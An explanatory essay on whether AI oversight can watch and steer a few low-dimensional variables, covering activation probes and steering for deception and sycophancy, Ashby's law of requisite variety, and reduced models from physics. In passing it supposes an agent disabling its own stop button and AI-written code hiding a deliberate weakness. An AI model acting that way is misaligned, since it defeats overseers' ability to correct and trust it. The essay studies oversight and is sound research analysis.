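# Can AI oversight target a few low-dimensional variables instead of matching the model's complexity?

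## What would it mean for a few variables to govern a model's behaviour?

AI oversight is the work of watching an AI system and intervening to keep its behaviour acceptable. People disagree about how complicated that work has to be. A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and one school holds that its overseer needs a comparable range of responses. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents inside companies, argues this strongly, starting from the law of requisite variety, W. Ross Ashby's rule that a regulator needs responses as varied as the disturbances it faces. It argues that the variety of AI agents grows combinatorially while human capacity stays fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". The other school compares oversight to medicine. A doctor cannot follow every cell in a patient, but learns a good deal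 from temperature and blood pressure, and treats the patient partly by bringing them back into range. If a model's dangerous behaviour similarly depends on a few quantities, an overseer could watch and adjust those and leave the rest alone.

Most of the difficulty is in the word "depends", and sorting it out takes some machinery.

### Parameters, activations and directions

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its parameters are the numbers that determine how it gets from text to prediction. Training sets them and they stay fixed afterwards, so two people talking to the same model use the same parameters. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from token to token.

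The computation passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers. Each layer computes a correction from the current lists for that token and the earlier ones, then adds it to the token's list. This running total is called the residual stream. Later layers get their input from it, so researchers who want to watch or steer a model mostly work there. The list is far shorter than the list of parameters. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with over two billion parameters, has 2,304 numbers per token in its residual stream.

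The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a fixed vector v in that space, here of length 1. The projection of the activations h onto v is a single number, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. If a toy model has three activations, h = (3, 1, −2), and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−2) × 0 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v from h leaves (1.44, −1.08, −2). This is the part of h orthogonal to v, meaning that its projection onto v is zero. Adding v to h gives (3.6, 1.8, −2), which raises the projection to 3.6 and leaves the orthogonal part unchanged.

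Activation steering does this inside a running model, usually adding some multiple of v and often at several layers. The simple result holds only at the layer where the vector is added, because later layers compute their corrections from the altered list, and those corrections can point in any direction.

Several directions together span a subspace. For example, v and w = (0, 0, 1) span a plane, in which h has the coordinates 2.6 and −2. Projecting Gemma's residual stream onto ten directions would reduce 2,304 numbers to ten.

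A common way to find a direction is to subtract one set of average activations from another. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same unfinished factual statements under two sets of standing instructions, one describing the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. Subtracting the average activations in the honest condition from those in the deceptive condition gives a "deception direction". Another way is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell the two sets of activations apart, and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary. With either method, a new text's score is the projection of its activations onto the direction.

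### Collective variables, slow variables, order parameters

A projection is a collective variable, meaning a single number that is computed from many parts of a system and summarises something about the whole. Temperature is a familiar example from physics. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is almost impossible to alter the momentum of one particular molecule in a glass of water, but easy to warm the glass.

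A slow variable changes much more slowly than the rest of the system, which adjusts to it. Ocean heat is an example. Weather changes within hours, while the sea takes so long to warm that it acts as a memory for the climate. In *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2021*, Wengenmayr explains the climate model that Klaus Hasselmann published in 1976 by comparing weather to an untrained dog darting about on its leash, and climate to a drunk man staggering slowly after it. The dog's tugs are enough to make the man wander, and fast variables can likewise move a slow one.

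An order parameter is a collective variable whose value shows which phase or regime a system is in. For example, with no outside magnet nearby, iron's magnetisation is zero above a certain temperature and grows from zero as the metal cools below it.

Any direction in activation space, even one picked at random, defines a collective variable. Whether that variable is slow or is an order parameter depends on the model and has to be established separately.

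### Slow on which clock?

A variable in a language model can be slow on three different time scales.

The shortest is within one answer, where the clock ticks once per token. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, take a sentence about photosynthesis as their example. A feature such as "discussion of plant biology" should stay active for the whole sentence, while "plural noun" comes and goes with single words. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how widely such speeds vary. A sparse autoencoder decomposes activations into thousands of candidate directions, or features, of which only a few are active at any token. Luo and colleagues gave each of 16,384 features a memory of its own:

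state now = λ × (state one token ago) + (1 − λ) × (activation now)

Training then set a λ between 0 and 1 for each feature. Once a feature with λ = 0.5 stops firing, its state halves at every token. With λ = 0.99, halving takes about 69 tokens. Most features' states decayed quickly, and a few decayed slowly. A probe on the slowest features predicted the subject of a text nearly as well as a probe on features selected using the subject labels.

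That is encouraging for the search for slow variables, but the few slow features are part of activity that grows more complex. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, rises steadily as a text goes on.

Within a conversation, each turn is one time step. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' activations were from their default persona over up to 15 turns. The activations drifted in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, but hardly at all in coding ones. The models' parameters stay constant during this drift.

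During training, the model's parameters change. *Emergent Misalignment* describes an experiment that fine-tuned (trained further) the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data with varying degrees of misalignment, and tested it at every saved checkpoint. On the medical data, hallucination jumped early in training. A quantity that changes only during training can help the developer, who can stop the run, but it is constant for anyone monitoring the finished model.

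### Four claims that come apart

Suppose the toy model misbehaves exactly when its projection onto v is above 3. At 2.6 it behaves. Add v, and at 3.6 it misbehaves. The third activation could be −2 or 500 and make no difference. An overseer of this model could ignore everything except one number. For a real model, "a few variables govern the behaviour" bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

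1. Readout: the variables reveal the behaviour.
2. Steering: changing the variables changes the behaviour.
3. Closure: the variables predict their own future.
4. Coverage: no important failure bypasses the variables.

Readout can hold without steering. Suppose the toy model's misbehaviour depends only on the third activation, and that this activation happened to rise and fall with the first two in every example collected. The projection onto v would still predict misbehaviour, but adding v would not change it.

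People take different risks after a loss they have settled than after one that is still on paper. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 4B tracks this distinction. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, the researchers built a direction at layer 18 that separated "realised" from "paper" outcomes on prompts not used to build it. They then added the direction, at strengths from −50 to +150, while the model answered 648 prompts about how much to bet and how much risk to take. The median change in both answers was zero at every strength. The mean bet rose slightly whether they pushed towards "realised" or towards "paper", whereas a direction that controlled betting should have opposite effects when pushed in opposite ways. They tried only one direction at one layer, so something else in the model may well control its bets, but they did not find it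 by finding a direction that reads the distinction.

Readout and steering can both hold without coverage. Suppose the toy model misbehaves when its projection onto v exceeds 3, and also when the third activation exceeds 10. The projection still detects and controls the first kind of failure, but it misses an input that produces h = (0, 0, 11), whose projection is zero. Lu and colleagues found a similar gap in a real model. Steering along their direction changes how readily the model takes on a role, and the model's position along it correlates with how often it goes on to give harmful answers. Yet the demon role gives more harmful answers than the angel role, even though the two lie about equally far from the default persona. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) also warns that an effect at one layer, under one way of editing the activations,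 is local evidence and cannot certify a model as safe.

Closure, the least familiar of the four, means that a set of variables forms a self-contained level. Rosas and colleagues illustrate it with the line of code c = a + b, where the value of c depends on a and b but not on any detail of the electrons in the transistors. Collective variables are not automatically closed. *Effective Dynamics and Transition Pathways from Koopman-Inspired Neural Learning of Collective Variables* (Sikorski, Donati and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in molecular simulation, the exact equation for how a collective variable moves still contains the full state of the molecule. For a chatbot, the obvious outside influence is the user, whose next message may affect a variable more than its own past values do.

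A lack of closure matters less when the variables are easier to measure again. A doctor who cannot forecast a fever can take the patient's temperature every hour. An overseer cannot rely on repeated measurement when a failure is sudden or irreversible, because the warning must come well before the failure.

### Many parameters, few quantities

A model can need billions of parameters for everything it does, from Portuguese grammar to sorting algorithms, but a single behaviour may vary along only a few directions, as the toy model's behaviour did along one. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* offers some evidence for this. It reports that fine-tuning on different narrow harmful tasks changes the parameters in similar directions, within shared low-dimensional subspaces.

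A few variables are not guaranteed to govern a model's behaviour, and whether they do depends on the behaviour. The language a model writes in is a favourable case. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found directions in two small models that suffice to switch the output between languages, though the geometry differs for English–Chinese and English–Spanish, and the middle layers are harder to steer.

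Deception looks harder. Bajwa and Poesio scored their probes by the chance that a random deceptive example outranks a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.992 on a test set where only the surrounding instructions made an answer deceptive, but 0.706 on one where the lie was in the answer itself. Steering on the second set moved the model's own yes-or-no verdicts on whether transcripts were deceptive by up to a third of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. Its generated replies barely changed, shifting by at most 1.3 points from 6.7 on an AI judge's ten-point scale. With sycophancy, agreeing with a user who is wrong, the same pipeline gave nearly the reverse. At one strength, one direction raised the judge's sycophancy score on maths questions from about 1 to 9.42, but the coherence of the text also collapsed. The results come from a single eight-billion-parameter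 model with 24 replies per setting, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though the differences between behaviours are harder to dismiss.

When steering fails, either the behaviour does not depend on a few directions or the researchers picked the wrong ones. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives a clear example of the second, from experiments that steered Llama 3.1 8B when two of its instructions conflicted, for example over output format. The direction that best separated the cases raised the steering score only from 0.132 to 0.156, while an average of four separate probes raised it to 0.530. How well a direction predicts the behaviour also matters. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied models that give up a position when a user pushes back, and removed the component of their activations that predicted giving in. Removing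 directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, even though the weaker one predicted it better than chance. Removing one that scored 0.778 cut capitulations by 4.8 percentage points.

Even a more thorough search can fail to find a few variables that control a behaviour. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorted responses into types by the role the model's written reasoning plays in them. Probes could predict the type, but across 11,556 generations, adding a probe's direction had no more effect than adding a random one, and intervening on subspaces of two, four and eight directions produced at best a partial shift, in one type, when the intervention was strong.

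## Must an overseer be as complex as the model it oversees?

People who think an overseer must be as complex as the model usually cite Ashby's law of requisite variety. This counting theorem requires an overseer to have enough different responses for the disturbances that threaten whatever it is protecting. The number of responses needed may be small even for a complex model, because the law doesn't refer to the model's internal complexity. It also leaves out how hard it is to choose the right response, which could be most of the difficulty in overseeing AI.

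### Ashby's game

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control in animals and machines, derived the law from a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). D chooses a row of a table, then R sees the choice and picks a column. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R tries to make it one particular letter. In the simplest table, each of the three rows contains a, b and c in a different order, so R can force any of the three letters whatever D does.

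Some tables make R's job trivial. If a column has the same entry in every row, R can play that column for ever without looking at D's move. Ashby set such cases aside and considered tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. His example has nine disturbances and three responses:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | f | f | k |
| Disturbance 2 | k | e | f |
| Disturbance 3 | m | k | a |
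| Disturbance 4 | b | b | b |
| Disturbance 5 | c | q | c |
| Disturbance 6 | h | h | m |
| Disturbance 7 | j | d | d |
| Disturbance 8 | a | p | j |
| Disturbance 9 | l | n | h |

Regulating means turning many disturbances into few outcomes, as a thermostat turns all sorts of weather into one temperature. In this table, each outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so R can use it for at most three rows. The nine rows therefore need at least three outcomes. In general, a table with r rows and c columns leaves at least r/c outcomes.

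That is a minimum, and a particular table can force more outcomes. R can get k in the first three rows, but no two of rows 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 share an entry, so every strategy leaves at least five outcomes. R can achieve five by playing for k, b, c, h and j. Having enough responses is therefore necessary but not sufficient for good regulation.

Measured in bits, variety is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, and the division becomes a subtraction:

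V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

O stands for the outcomes. Nine disturbances are 3.17 bits and three responses are 1.58 bits, so the outcomes must have at least 1.58 bits, which means at least three outcomes. Doubling R's responses can at best halve the number of outcomes.

Counting treats a daily disturbance and a once-a-century one alike. Entropy, written H, takes frequency into account: it is the average uncertainty about something, in bits, and it equals the variety when all possibilities are equally likely. Write E for the outcome and H(E|R) for the uncertainty about E that remains once R is known. The no-repeat condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that for a known response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then:

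H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The two sides of the equation are both the joint entropy of D and R. The next step uses the no-repeat condition, and the last holds because knowing R cannot, on average, make E more uncertain. Rearranging gives:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

The bracketed term is the mutual information between disturbance and response, or how many bits of information R's behaviour carries about D's. If an overseer picks among four responses uniformly at random, its responses have 2 bits of entropy, but the bracketed term is zero and the overseer does not reduce the entropy of the outcome. Ashby likewise concluded that R can regulate no more than it can communicate. According to *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015), researchers in control theory and computational mechanics rederived this inequality independently.

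### One response for many disturbances

The no-repeat condition does much of the work in this proof, and Ashby relaxed it himself. Suppose each outcome occurs k times in every column. An outcome can now serve for up to k × c rows, and the floor drops to:

V_O ≥ V_D − log₂ k − V_R

(The book has log V_R as the last term, which is a slip, since V_R is already a logarithm.)

Suppose a chatbot can receive 1,024 different harmful requests, or 10 bits. If no response gives the same outcome for two requests, an overseer with four responses would leave at least 256 different outcomes, and it would need 1,024 responses to leave only one. Now suppose the 1,024 are four requests in 256 wordings each, and the wording doesn't affect the outcome. Each response then gives the same outcome for all 256 wordings of a request, so k is 256, or 8 bits, and four responses (2 bits) can be enough, because 10 − 8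 − 2 = 0. The overseer has to recognise which of the four requests it faces, but it can ignore the wording, which makes up the other 8 bits.

The log k term represents regulation that happens without anyone making a decision. Ashby compared a tortoise, whose shell reduces blows and bites of every kind to much the same negligible disturbance, with a fencer, who wears no armour and must watch and parry each thrust. An AI agent without a network connection is easier to oversee because its attempts to send data out all fail, as blows to the shell do, and the overseer doesn't have to distinguish between them.

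A stop button can be the extreme case. If stopping the model is safe whatever it was about to do, the "stop" column has the same entry in every row. An overseer whose only response is to stop the model has 0 bits of variety, but it can then hold the outcome constant against any number of disturbances.

This overseer is also useless, because it stops harmless requests too. If the target includes getting work done, the overseer needs to continue when a request is harmless and stop when it is not. Choosing between these two responses takes one bit per request, however large the model is. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect decision carries only about 0.011 bits of information on average.

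Stopping is not always safe. A program that halts halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both unusable, and stopping a model does nothing about a password it has already posted. Different failures then need different responses, but there may still be far fewer responses than failures. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a butler who does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can serve gin to Mrs B and sherry to either man, so he needs only two drinks for the three possible guests and only has to find out whether the guest is Mrs B.

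An overseer needs at least one response that works for each disturbance. If the smallest set of responses that covers every disturbance is stop, undo, revoke the password and call an engineer, the overseer needs 2 bits to choose among them.

### The law applied to AI

Most applications of the law to AI go further than the theorem supports. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) starts from Ashby's point that a controller facing ten states needs an appropriate response to each, then explicitly generalises this into a "law of requisite complexity", under which a controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. Ashby's proof does not cover this step from variety to complexity. The overseer in the chatbot example needs four responses whether the chatbot has a million parameters or a trillion.

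Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argued that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He considered the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and required 100% certainty. One of his arguments, drawn from Ashby, is that a superintelligence faces nearly infinite possibilities, so it needs enormous variety to behave safely, and people cannot limit its outputs without removing that variety. Restrictions do have this drawback, but removing a response that never leads to an acceptable outcome does not weaken the regulator. Whether dangerous responses can be removed without losing useful ones depends on the system, and Ashby's law does not settle it.

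Yampolskiy also cites a limit from Touchette and Lloyd, who analysed feedback control with information theory. Each bit that a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that information. An overseer can remove a great deal of entropy without any information by cutting the network connection or stopping every run. But the limit implies that an overseer must gather information about the runs to stop the harmful ones and keep the rest.

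*The CASE Framework*, the proposal for governing company AI agents, writes the law as an inequality between the variety of the oversight system, H(O), and the entropy of the agents' behaviour, H(A):

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which can never exceed H(O), so every overseer satisfies the inequality. Even an overseer that always responds the same way satisfies it, because H(O) is then 0, H(A|O) equals H(A), and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. Ashby's version is demanding because it instead subtracts the uncertainty in the outcome, which the overseer wants to keep low.

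A further inequality in the framework does make a demand:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

G is the gain from tools such as automated triage, summaries and rules that send only exceptions to people. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, and whether it does depends heavily on what V_agents counts. The framework defines V_agents as behaviour that requires regulation, but also assumes that it grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy. That growth describes all possible behaviour, including behaviour that needs no regulation.

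Even for behaviour that does require regulation, combinatorial growth is less alarming when measured in bits. Ten agents, each either safe or in need of stopping, have 1,024 joint states, but that is 10 bits, which ten people with one switch each can supply. Each additional agent doubles the number of joint states but requires only one more switch. The framework similarly recommends that each team supervise its own agents.

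The division works only while the agents can be judged separately. In one of the framework's hypothetical scenarios, an agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records that conclusion in a shared memory. Other agents read it and start locking accounts. Each lockout looks reasonable given what the agent has read, so ten people each watching one agent could all choose not to use their switches.

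*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to Ashby by separating what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (effective variety). Ashby's law applies to effective variety. A powerful heater can still fail in a blizzard if its owner has set it never to run at full power, and a stop button is little help if staff are afraid to press it. Variety also has a time dimension. A thermostat that takes one reading a year cannot keep a room at a steady temperature, and a defence that can shoot down any one missile may fail against a thousand at once.

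The same paper describes a trade-off between variety and alignment, in which rules that keep a subordinate aligned usually limit how it can respond to unexpected events. It also gives an example that favours oversight through a few variables. A shepherd with a dog can steer a herd without controlling each sheep.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, applies the law to argue against one-off audits. If an audit is the only oversight, it happens once, while the agents keep choosing new courses of action. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", and that limited claim is hard to dispute.

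### What counts as a disturbance?

In the argument that a more capable AI must escape human control because it has more variety, the AI is player D and its abilities are extra rows in the table. Extra rows matter only if they threaten an essential variable and need a response the overseer lacks. For example, a model that learns Portuguese has many more possible outputs. Some will be harmful in new ways, but many will be translations of harmful outputs that the overseer already handles, and the same two or three responses will work for them.

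One of Ashby's exercises shows how little of the available information can be relevant. An insect's optic nerve has 100 fibres that each carry 20 bits per second, for a total of 2,000. The insect has to defend itself against ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any second. Tracking these dangers takes at most 10 bits per second, however much else there is to see.

Ashby also argued that large systems are hard to regulate because of the variety in the disturbances, not because of their size. He expected variety to increase with size, because uncertainty about the initial state of any part counts as disturbance, and so does whatever reaches a part from outside. The first source applies less to a language model than to a brain, because the model's developer can read every parameter and activation. The second applies in full, since users can type anything.

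Ashby's work also supports critics of small overseers. He expected the law of requisite variety to dominate when a regulator is much smaller than the system it regulates, and rearranging the regulator internally does not remove that limit. He thought that an economist or a psychotherapist of fixed capacity would have to choose which problems to control and which to neglect. An AI overseer that had to make the same choice would leave some problems uncovered.

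A capable agent can also defeat oversight by changing what the overseer's responses do. Ashby's game takes the table of outcomes as given, as the "hard external world" that R faces. But an agent that disables its own stop button changes the entries in the "stop" column. The overseer then loses even if it has more responses than there are disturbances, so it needs to keep its responses working as well as have enough of them.

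*Special Operations Forces* (2016) argues that the law of requisite variety alone cannot explain how an organism regulates itself when forces act on it at several scales, so good control needs responses that are both varied enough and at the right scale. For example, an overseer with many ways to correct a single reply may have no way to deal with a fault that appears in every copy of a model at once.

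### One bit can be hard to get

The number of responses an overseer needs does not measure how hard it is to choose between them. In Ashby's game, R is given the full table and D's move. The overseer of a language model is given neither, and has to infer which row it is in from text, actions and perhaps activations.

A reviewer who has to accept or reject 100,000 lines of AI-written code is making a one-bit decision. But finding out whether the code contains a deliberate weakness could take months, and anyone less skilled than the AI may be unable to see it. This is the best argument that an overseer must match the model, though in skill and computing power rather than in variety.

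Mathematics has cleaner examples of yes-or-no answers that are hard to compute. Whether a program will ever halt is a yes-or-no question, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most yes-or-no functions need enormous circuits. With 100 binary inputs, his counting argument implies that most of them need more than 10²⁸ logic gates. These theorems show that a problem needing only two responses can be as hard as any other. They do not show that misbehaviour is hard to detect, since "harmful" is not a randomly chosen function and people recognise plenty of harm at a glance.

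Sometimes the overseer's records don't contain the information needed to detect a breach. Janssen describes two agents in one company. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to message the trading desk. A log of permitted actions looks the same whether or not the second agent's message drew on what the first agent read, so no amount of computing on that log will reveal a breach. The remedy is to record where information came from, which means choosing better variables to watch.

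An overseer can also get its information too late. Ashby considered regulators that detect a disturbance only through its effect on the essential variable, as a thermostat responds only once the water has cooled. Such a regulator cannot be perfect, because the steadier it holds the variable, the less information it gets about the disturbance. It still works well when small errors appear before large ones. Oversight that relies on incidents works the same way. It can correct a chatbot that gradually becomes ruder, but it can't correct an agent in time if the agent's first visible error is irreversible.

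The overseer may be able to get the bit from the model. If the model has already computed that a request is harmful or that its own answer is false, the result may be present in its activations, where a probe could read it with little computation. The overseer can then be much simpler than the model because the model has done the computing. If the model has not computed the result, or represents it in a form that the probe does not read, the overseer has to compute the bit itself.

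### Does the overseer need a model of the model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Yampolskiy uses it in his other argument from cybernetics. He argues that control requires a model and that people cannot model a superintelligence, so they cannot control one. Whether his conclusion follows depends on what "model" means in the proof.

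The set-up resembles Ashby's game. The system is in some state, the regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The regulator may respond to a given state the same way every time or choose its response at random. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.

Suppose a room ends up warm 60% of the time and cold 30%, and the other 10% of the time the system is in a state where the regulator can choose either. If it always chooses warm, the split is 70 to 30 and the entropy is 0.88 bits. If it always chooses cold, the split is 60 to 40 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. Choosing each half the time gives 0.93 bits, which is worse than always choosing warm. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so its minimum is always at one of the extremes, and the best regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If several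 responses would produce that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

The regulator's response is then a function of the system's state, and "model" in the theorem means only this function. Yampolskiy quotes the claim that the best and simplest regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which would mean that their states match one to one. The proof establishes only a homomorphism, a mapping that can send many states of the system to one state of the regulator. A thermostat, for example, maps every arrangement of the molecules in a room to one of two states, on or off. If stopping the system always produced the same outcome, a regulator that stopped it in every state would also count as a model, even though it would contain no detail about the system.

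So the theorem sets no minimum level of detail. It also does not require the regulator to predict anything, so it does not bear on closure. Low entropy means that outcomes are consistent, whether or not they are good, so a regulator that reliably freezes the room does as well by this measure as one that reliably warms it. Janssen adds that the theorem applies only to overseers who can sense, decide and affect what happens next, which excludes an evaluator that only reviews what has already happened.

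Yampolskiy's argument therefore needs the stronger premise that people could not understand any simplified picture of a superintelligence that was good enough to regulate it. That could be true, particularly if the system looks for failures that the overseer's picture leaves out. But the theorem does not prove this premise, which is about whether a picture simple enough for people to understand can cover enough to regulate the system.

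Other writers who invoke the theorem ask for much less than a copy. Chin and colleagues want a model of the features that control requires. *The CASE Framework* would give supervisors summaries of what each agent intends, what it may do and how far it has deviated, instead of raw records of everything it did. Both approaches represent many different states the same way, and it is an open question whether some of those states need different responses.

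### Ashby's advice for very large systems

Ashby devoted a chapter to regulators that are much smaller than what they regulate. Such a regulator can lower its standards or acquire more capacity. Otherwise, it can succeed only if the disturbances have less variety than they seem to because their components are not independent. Ashby called this lack of independence a constraint. For example, a hundred yes-or-no quantities have 100 bits of variety if each varies freely, but only 3 bits if the same three underlying yes-or-no quantities determine them all. The case for overseeing a model through a few variables assumes that its failures are constrained in this way.

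Repetition is the constraint Ashby examined most closely. Suppose a water bath faces three kinds of disturbance, which are a cold draught, sunshine and a cold object placed in the water. Over a year it might meet 400 disturbances, in any of 3⁴⁰⁰ possible orders, a number with 191 digits. A regulator with one rule for each kind of disturbance can handle every order, whereas a regulator that needed a separate plan for each order would be unworkable.

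Much of the apparent variety in AI agents' behavior may be of this kind, with long, unique sequences made up of a few types of step. The three rules work because the right response to a draught does not depend on what came before it. Janssen's two agents are a counterexample, because their steps may be unacceptable in combination even though each is acceptable alone.

Ashby also considered how a regulator could find the right response among a vast number of candidates. He imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Checking a million atoms per second would take far longer than the universe has existed. Repeatedly asking which half of the remaining atoms contains it would take about 243 questions, or just over four minutes at one per second.

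The halving method needs questions that divide the possibilities into groups. Ashby gave the example of a machine with 50 dials, each with 25 settings, which has about 10⁷⁰ combinations. If each dial affects a separate part of the machine, and each part can be checked alone, someone can set the dials one by one in at most 1,250 trials. This doesn't work if every dial affects every part. Ashby thought that most systems on Earth can be divided into separate parts like this, and that life could not exist otherwise.

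A regulator can also build another regulator with more capacity than its own. People who could never read every output of a model can build an automated monitor that does, and the law then applies to the people and the monitor together. But they have to choose a good monitor from all the possible ones, and they can do that only if they have some way to tell when it is wrong.

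## When can a system of many variables be watched and steered through a few?

People who build a monitor need a way to tell when it is wrong. Physicists and engineers routinely replace a system of many variables with a system of a few, and for some systems they can prove how large the error will be. Whether they can depends less on the number of variables than on how those variables are connected and what the overseer wants to know.

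### Fast variables that follow slow ones

A small example has two variables, x and y:

dx/dt = x − xy

e × dy/dt = x² − y

The terms dx/dt and dy/dt are rates of change, and e is a fixed positive number. The second equation pulls y towards x², and a smaller e makes the pull faster. With e = 0.01, the gap between y and x² shrinks by more than 99% in 0.05 units of time, which is too short for x to move much. From then on y is nearly x², and putting x² in place of y in the first equation gives:

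dx/dt = x − x³

This one-variable equation approximates the full two-variable system well. It correctly predicts that x settles at 1 from any positive start and at −1 from any negative start. It also predicts that small deviations near 1 fade at a rate of 2 per unit of time, compared with 2.04 in the full system.

With e = 1, y adjusts about as slowly as x moves, and the reduction fails. When x is 0.5, it rises at a rate of 0.5 if y is 0 and falls at the same rate if y is 2, so knowing x is not enough to tell whether it is rising or falling. The full system also overshoots 1 and swings back. No equation containing only x can reproduce that, because x could never get past 1 in such an equation.

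The physicist Hermann Haken's slaving principle describes a general case in which a few variables govern many. Near the point where a system changes regime, a few of its modes (patterns in which many parts move together) grow or shrink slowly, while the others decay fast. The fast modes then follow the slow ones, which serve as order parameters. Haken's standard example was the laser, in which a vast number of atoms produce a light wave, and the strength of that wave organises the atoms.

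Time-scale separation also affects steering. Suppose the small system with e = 0.01 has settled at x = 1, and someone doubles y. Then y quickly returns to its previous value, and x dips by only about 1%. No change to y, however large, can move the system to the other resting state at x = −1. Both terms in the equation for x have x as a factor, so x can shrink towards zero but never cross it. Reaching the other state requires changing x directly.

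But the reduced equation is valid only while y follows x, because y stops x from growing. If a fault held y at zero, x would grow without limit, but the equation x − x³ would still predict that it settles at 1.

### Choosing variables for a molecule

Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of every atom in a molecule. Most of that motion is vibration, and the events chemists care about are rare. Butane has four carbon and ten hydrogen atoms, so 42 coordinates, but one collective variable, the angle by which the carbon chain twists around its middle bond, describes much of its interesting behaviour. The angle usually stays near 180° (the "anti" state) or near 60° or 300° (the two "gauche" states). Around room temperature, the molecule switches from anti to gauche roughly once every 90 picoseconds.

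Sule, Mehta and Cameron (2025), in *Learning collective variables that preserve transition rates*, say that a collective variable should distinguish the long-lived states, help simulations reach rare events sooner, and reproduce the statistics of the full system. These requirements correspond loosely to readout, steering and closure. The third is hard to meet because collective variables are not automatically closed.

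A common fix is to average the influence of the discarded coordinates over all arrangements of the atoms that share the same value of the collective variable. Zhang and Schütte (2024), in *On finding optimal collective variables for complex systems*, proved that among models without memory, whose next value depends only on the present one, the resulting model is the closest to the full process in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

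The best model without memory can still be poor if the variable is a bad choice. Researchers therefore also check whether the reduced model gets particular time scales and transition rates right. Sule and colleagues compared three variables based on butane's twist angle:

| Variable | Anti-to-gauche switches per 100 picoseconds |
|---|---|
| None (full simulation) | 1.13 ± 0.08 |
| Angle | 1.41 |
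| Sine and cosine of the angle | 1.19 |
| Cosine alone | 1.52 |

The cosine does worst, partly because it is 0.5 at both 60° and 300° and so does not distinguish the two gauche states. The sine and cosine together hold the same information as the angle but avoid its jump from 360° to 0°. Their results match the full simulation to within its uncertainty. The researchers also trained a neural network to find a variable, and that variable had an error of nearly 10%. It needed the positions of the hydrogen atoms, which chemists usually discard as too light to matter.

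All three variables in the table give too many switches, because averaging can only raise the transition rate in systems like this one. Sikorski and colleagues show similarly that slow patterns fade at least as fast in the reduced model as in the full one. An overseer would welcome errors in this direction, since they overestimate the risk of a rare event. But these results apply to systems at equilibrium whose statistics look the same forwards and backwards in time, and conversations lack that symmetry.

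A variable that tells states apart does not guarantee closure. Frédéric Legoll and Tony Lelièvre published a two-dimensional example in 2010, in which a particle moves randomly in a steep valley that follows the curve y = 1 − x², with resting places at x = 1 and x = −1. Two candidate variables, x and x × exp(−2y), always have the same sign, so they show equally well which side the particle is on. But the reduced model built on x had a 23% error in how long the particle stays on each side, while the error of the model built on x × exp(−2y) was less than 1%.

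The difference comes from the fast jitter across the valley, which runs in the direction (2x, 1). The first candidate has gradient (1, 0), and the jitter's projection onto it is 2x, so the jitter changes the variable. The second has a gradient proportional to (1, −2x), which is orthogonal to the jitter because 2x − 2x = 0, so small movements across the valley leave it unchanged. Comparing how well the candidates classify the particle's side would give no reason to prefer the second, but researchers usually choose probes for language models by how well they classify.

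Sikorski and colleagues determine how many variables a molecule needs from how much of each pattern survives one time step. If 99% survives, the pattern takes about 100 steps to fade to 37% of its size, and if half survives, it takes about 1.4. When a few patterns fade slowly and all the others fade quickly, the slow ones are the natural variables to keep. Without such a gap, there is no natural number of variables to keep.

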